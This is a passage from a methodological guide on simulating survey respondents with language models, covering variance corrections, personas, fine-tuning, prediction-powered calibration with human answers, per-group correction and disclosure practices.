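Some of the gain may come from overlap between the map's questions, such as how important God is in a person's life, and the test questions, which include how important religion is. A persona that contains one answer reveals much of the other. Value personas can also make over-determination worse, as they did in *Answering the persona, not the person*. Abels and colleagues compared averages and spread, which would not reveal over-determination.

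The simulated answers still varied too little, so the researchers added a correction. Raising the temperature spreads answers out, but it also tends to pull their average toward the middle of the scale. Their method compensates for this:

qₖ ∝ pₖ^(1/T) × exp(βrₖ)

Here pₖ is the model's original probability for answer k, rₖ is that answer's value on the scale, and qₖ is the corrected probability. T sets the spread, and β restores the original average.

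Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 1%, 1%, 4%, 90% and 4% to the answers 1 to 5. The average is 3.95 and the variance is 0.21. With T = 2 alone, the average falls to 3.68. Adding the right β brings the average back to 3.95. The probabilities are then about 2.5%, 3.5%, 10%, 65% and 19%, and the variance is 0.65.

Abels and colleagues chose T for each question using human answers to the other questions, and the corrected spread came close to the human one. But the method leaves the average unchanged, even when it is wrong. It also corrects each item separately, so the variation it adds is uncorrelated across items. In the earlier factor-model example, two items correlated at 0.52 in both samples, but the simulated answers had a variance of only 0.31 (0.16 of it from the trait), compared with 1.24 for people. Raising the simulated variance to 1.24 this way would correct each item's spread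 but lower the correlation between items to 0.16/1.24 = 0.13.

### Interviews and fine-tuning

In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues used transcripts of two-hour interviews with 1,000 Americans as personas. Hullman and colleagues report that the simulations reproduced people's answers to the General Social Survey 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. If people repeat 80% of their answers, a score of 85% means the simulation gets 68% right. Toubia and colleagues (2025) built personas of 2,058 people from surveys and other personal information, and reached 88% on behavioral economics experiments. Neither score measures whether answers to different items relate to each other as they do among people.

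Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025) looked at that question in a small follow-up, *Leveraging Interview-Informed LLMs to Model Survey Responses*. They interviewed staff of after-school programs for 15 to 25 minutes and had three models fill in a 15-item questionnaire about why people exercise. Adding the interviews made the answers of GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet more varied, and interview content mattered more than demographics. The models followed the general pattern of answers to individual items but did not reproduce the questionnaire's structure. This is weak evidence about value scales because the questionnaire doesn't measure values and, with only 19 people, even the structure of the human answers is uncertain. Interview-based personas also save less money than other personas because the researcher still has to recruit each person.

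Fine-tuning trains the model further on real survey answers. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, tested how well this works with a small sample. They used a 2020 survey in which 1,466 South Koreans rated the accuracy of 36 claims about COVID-19, half of them false. They trained the open model Qwen3-8B on 74 people's answers and had it simulate the other 1,392. For each person, they calculated how much higher the true claims scored than the false ones, then correlated this difference with 12 characteristics, such as age and open-mindedness.

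| Method | Agreement with human correlations (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|
| No training, all claims in one call | 0.56 |
| No training, one claim per call | 0.80 |
| Fine-tuned, answers written as text | 0.60 |
| Fine-tuned, answers from an added classifier | 0.85 |

The best fine-tuned version was not clearly better than asking a model without fine-tuning about one claim at a time, since their confidence intervals overlapped. Its distribution of scores was clearly closer to the human one, but it explained only about 14% of the differences between individuals. Among conservatives, agreement with the human correlations fell to 0.40 (95% interval 0.00 to 0.65). If the 74 people mirrored the full sample, only about 11 were conservatives. The survey measured beliefs about facts, but a model trained on few members of a group could also misjudge their values.

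### Why past agreement is not enough

After such repairs, a simulation may match people on many questions. Hullman and colleagues argue that no number of matches can guarantee a match on the next question. They draw on a framework by Ludwig and colleagues (2025) that has two conditions.

To substitute simulated answers for human ones on a new question, the model must not have trained on the questions in its record. Its errors on the new question must also leave the result being measured unchanged, which means they must cancel out if the result is an average and be unrelated to party if it is a gap between parties. Small errors on every earlier question don't guarantee this. Checking it requires human answers to the new question, and a researcher who had enough of those would not need simulated ones.

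Accuracy also varies by topic. When Cui and colleagues tested models on 156 published experiments, the models reproduced 77% of main effects overall but only 42% in studies of socially sensitive topics such as race and gender. A good record on consumer preferences is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on questions about religion or immigration.

### Calibration with human answers

Calibration avoids this problem by measuring the error on the question at hand. The researcher asks n real people the question and also simulates each of them. A much larger number, N, of simulated people answer it as well. The estimate of the average is

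estimate = mean simulated answer + mean of (human answer − simulated answer)

The first mean covers the N simulated people and the second covers the n real people. Suppose 10,000 simulated people average 4.6 on a tradition item, 500 real people average 4.1, and the simulations of those 500 average 4.5. The estimate is 4.6 + (4.1 − 4.5) = 4.2, which is slightly higher than the real people's average because their personas suggest they happen to be less traditional than the population.

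Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. In *The Mixed Subjects Design*, Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025) proposed it for behavioral research, treating people's answers as the gold standard and simulated answers as extra information.

The simple version can be worse than using the human answers alone. If human and simulated answers have the same variance and a correlation of 0.3, the errors vary 1.4 times as much as the human answers do, so 500 people provide only as much information as about 357. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by giving the simulated answers a weight, λ:

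estimate = human mean + λ × (mean of N simulated answers − mean of n simulated counterparts)

If the simulated answers are uninformative, λ is close to 0 and the estimate is just the human average. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the best weight and the resulting variance:

λ = Cov(Y, f) / [(1 + n/N) × Var(f)]

variance = (Var(Y)/n) × [1 − r² × N/(n + N)]

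Y is a person's answer, f is the simulated answer for the same person, and r is the correlation between them. When N is much larger than n, the estimate has the same variance as one from n/(1 − r²) human answers alone, so n/(1 − r²) is the effective sample size.

| Correlation r | Effective sample size with 500 people |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 505 |
| 0.3 | 549 |
| 0.6 | 781 |
| 0.8 | 1,389 |

With only 500 additional simulated people instead of a very large number, the figure for r = 0.6 falls from 781 to 610.

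Gains in practice have been modest. Hullman and colleagues report that Broska's team combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 simulated ones, which raised the effective sample size to at most 11,275. The formula gives that result at a correlation of about 0.35. For yes-or-no questions, Chen, Guo and Li show that no other way of using the same predictions does better in large samples. For rating scales, a nonlinear correction may help a little.

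Flattening need not lower r, since λ can stretch the simulated answers back out. But *Regression for the Mean* (2024) shows that when predictions vary too little and the human sample is small, the estimate of λ becomes so noisy that calibration may not reduce the error.

*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tested calibration on questions about diet, living standards and the US Supreme Court. Without calibration, the four simulation methods missed the true average by 35 to 86%, averaged over the questions. With answers from 100 people and the best weight, the error fell to between 3 and 5%. Most of the improvement came from the human answers, since adding simulated answers raised the effective sample size by only 1 to 7% on average.

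In *Beyond the Mean*, calibration also helped the worst of four untrained simulations but made the other three, which were already accurate, slightly worse. The true average rating of the false claims was 2.04, and the simulations gave averages from 1.77 to 2.06. After calibration with the 74 people, all four estimates were 2.11 or 2.12, probably because they had moved close to those people's average.

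### What calibration assumes

Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, list three assumptions:

- the people who answer come from the same population as the additional simulated people;
- the model did not train on those people's answers;
- the researcher has every fact the persona needs for everyone in both samples.

Weighting can fix the mismatch in the first assumption if some groups are more likely to answer and the researcher knows by how much. It fails if people's decision to answer depends on the value being measured in a way the recorded facts do not capture. Song, Kluger and colleagues found that every method is then biased, including using the human answers alone.

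Confidence intervals will be too narrow if the same human answers are used for both fine-tuning and calibration. A fine-tuned model may have memorized the answers it trained on, which would make its errors on those people smaller than its errors on others. The researcher therefore has to divide the human sample between training and calibration. With 1,000 human answers about diet, Krsteski and colleagues got the smallest error by using 20% for fine-tuning and 80% for calibration. Answers used to choose a prompt also have to be kept out of the calibration set.

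Standard errors also have to account for people who answer several questions or annotate several texts. *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) extends the variance formula to such data.

*When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users* (2026) explains that the minimum number of human answers depends on the subgroup, how varied the answers are and how well the two samples overlap, among other things. Researchers can estimate r in a small pilot and use the formula to see whether the gain is worth the effort. They should also calculate r for a regression that uses the same demographic facts and is fitted to other people's answers. If the regression predicts as well as the language model, it can replace the model in the calibration.

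Van Loon and Kanopka's *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* likewise uses predictions to supplement human answers in experiments. Their software package, *mixedsubjects* (2026), offers seven estimators and helps researchers divide a budget between human and simulated answers.

### Correcting each group separately

A correction based on everyone's average error can leave group differences wrong. Suppose simulated answers are 0.1 too high for Democrats and 0.6 too high for Republicans, with equal numbers of each. Subtracting the average error of 0.35 from every answer leaves Democrats' answers 0.25 too low and Republicans' 0.25 too high, so the gap between the parties is still off by 0.5. Subtracting 0.1 from Democrats' answers and 0.6 from Republicans' removes the error.

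When Krsteski and colleagues applied one overall correction to their diet data, the error fell in six of seven subgroups but rose from 4.6% to 7.3% for women.

*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* corrects the estimates for each group separately. It estimates how offensive or polite texts seem to annotators of different ages, using 200 human annotations per trial. The table shows GPT-5.2's average error in percentage points over 20 trials.

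| Error for annotators aged 50 or over | Offensiveness | Politeness |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, no persona | 27.9 | 11.5 |
| Model alone, with persona | 28.4 | 12.9 |
| Corrected, annotators sampled at random | 5.6 | 13.6 |
| Corrected, more annotators from hard groups | 5.2 | 11.2 |

The correction removed about four-fifths of the error on offensiveness but barely helped on politeness, probably because only 9 to 12 of the 200 annotations came from people over 50. The last row uses a method that predicts which groups the model will simulate poorly and collects more annotations from them. It helped the oldest group but raised the average error across the three age groups from 3.9 to 6.0 points on offensiveness. The method is therefore useful when a study depends on the group that is hardest to simulate, but not as a default.

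Correcting each group separately also changes the expected gain. According to Chen, Guo and Li, the relevant r is the correlation within each group. A model that relies on party labels might have a correlation of 0.6 across all voters but 0.2 within each party. Using it would then be equivalent to having a 56% larger sample for the overall average, but only a 4% larger sample for each party's average.

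### A corrected average doesn't repair an item

Calibration corrects an estimate but leaves the simulated answers unchanged. In the earlier example where the simulated loading was 0.1 instead of 0.8, the real and simulated averages were both 3.5, so the correction is zero and simulated traditionalists and skeptics still answer almost alike. Even if the averages differed, subtracting a constant would change only the intercept.

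A researcher who wants to estimate a relationship between variables must calibrate that relationship directly. Calibration works for regression coefficients as well as averages. In principle, a researcher could also calibrate every variance and covariance in a questionnaire and fit a factor model to the results. But if the simulated answers are related to each other in the wrong way, the corrected structure will come almost entirely from the human answers, and the simulation will add little.

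### Narrowing the use, or using people

A simulation that fails these tests can still help plan a study. Researchers can use it to find confusing instructions, test their analysis code or list arguments before a real deliberation. They can also use it to generate hypotheses, then test the promising ones on people.

Screening hypotheses this way works only if the model can distinguish real effects from absent ones. Suppose 10 of 100 hypotheses are true. At the highest rates Cui and colleagues found, the simulation would produce an effect for 81% of the true hypotheses and 83% of the false ones. About 8 true hypotheses and 75 false ones would pass, leaving about 10% true, the same share as before screening. Some effects that the original studies didn't find in people may have been real but too small to detect, and other models did better. Still, researchers should measure both rates before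 trusting a simulated screening.

Small effects are the hardest to predict. Hullman and colleagues cite work by Manning and colleagues in which simulations correctly predicted the direction of 10 out of 12 effects, and the two errors were among the smaller effects. It is therefore safer to use simulations to rank possible designs than to rely on the simulated effect sizes, though the order of closely ranked designs is unreliable.

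Human answers are an imperfect standard for judging a simulation, because people answer inconsistently and survey samples are biased. But random inconsistency averages out as the sample grows, and researchers can measure it by asking people the same questions twice, whereas a language model's systematic error remains however many personas they add. Inconsistency also limits how much any simulation can add to a human survey. Ahn and colleagues found that 61% of the variance in people's answers was stable in one dataset. At that level, even perfect knowledge of the stable part would make a sample of 500 people at most as informative as a sample of about 1,280.

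Sampling bias is the more serious problem, but simulations have it too. Personas taken from a survey leave out the people who refused to answer, and calibrating a simulation to a human sample carries over that sample's bias. What a model knows about the missing people comes from text that is also unrepresentative, and nobody can check it without their answers. Money saved elsewhere is better spent on reaching them. The objection does justify caution about small human studies. If two random halves of the human data disagree with each other as much as the simulation disagrees with the people, the simulation has not clearly failed.

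### Choosing a remedy and reporting it

| Failed test | Claims it rules out | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Individual accuracy no better than a lookup table | What a particular person would answer | Value or interview personas, then retest; otherwise use the table |
| Average | How important a value is in the population | Calibrate with human answers to the same items |
| Spread within groups | How much people disagree; required sample size | Correct the spread for single items; use people for whole scales |
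| Differences between groups | Which group values something more, and by how much | Calibrate within each group |
| Configural invariance | Any score for the value | Use people |
| Equal loadings | How the value relates to attitudes or behavior | Free the item if most others hold; otherwise calibrate the relationship |
| Equal intercepts | Differences in the average level of the value | Free the shifted items and compare latent averages |
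| Equal error variances only | Comparisons of plain scale scores | Compare latent traits |
| Correlations between values | Which values conflict or go together | Calibrate the correlations or use people |
| DIF in one group | Comparisons with that group using that item | Free the item for that group, or drop it everywhere and rescore the real people |
| Most items shift, or anchors disagree | Any comparison of the trait | Use people |
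| Debate no different from monologue | That discussion changed opinions | Use the debate only to collect arguments |

A researcher who publishes results from simulated people should disclose:

- the model, its version, the dates of the runs and settings such as temperature and reasoning mode;
- the full prompt, its language, every fact in the persona, and whether the model saw all the items in one call;
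- the number of different personas, the runs per persona, and the number of refusals and unreadable answers;
- how the researcher recruited the human sample, its size in each group and any weights;
- which human answers served for choosing prompts, training, calibration and final testing;
- every test planned and run, including failures and models that did not converge, with the human ceiling for each;
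- which items the researcher freed or dropped, and the results for real people with and without them;
- for calibrated results, r and λ in each group, and the estimate and confidence interval from the human answers alone.
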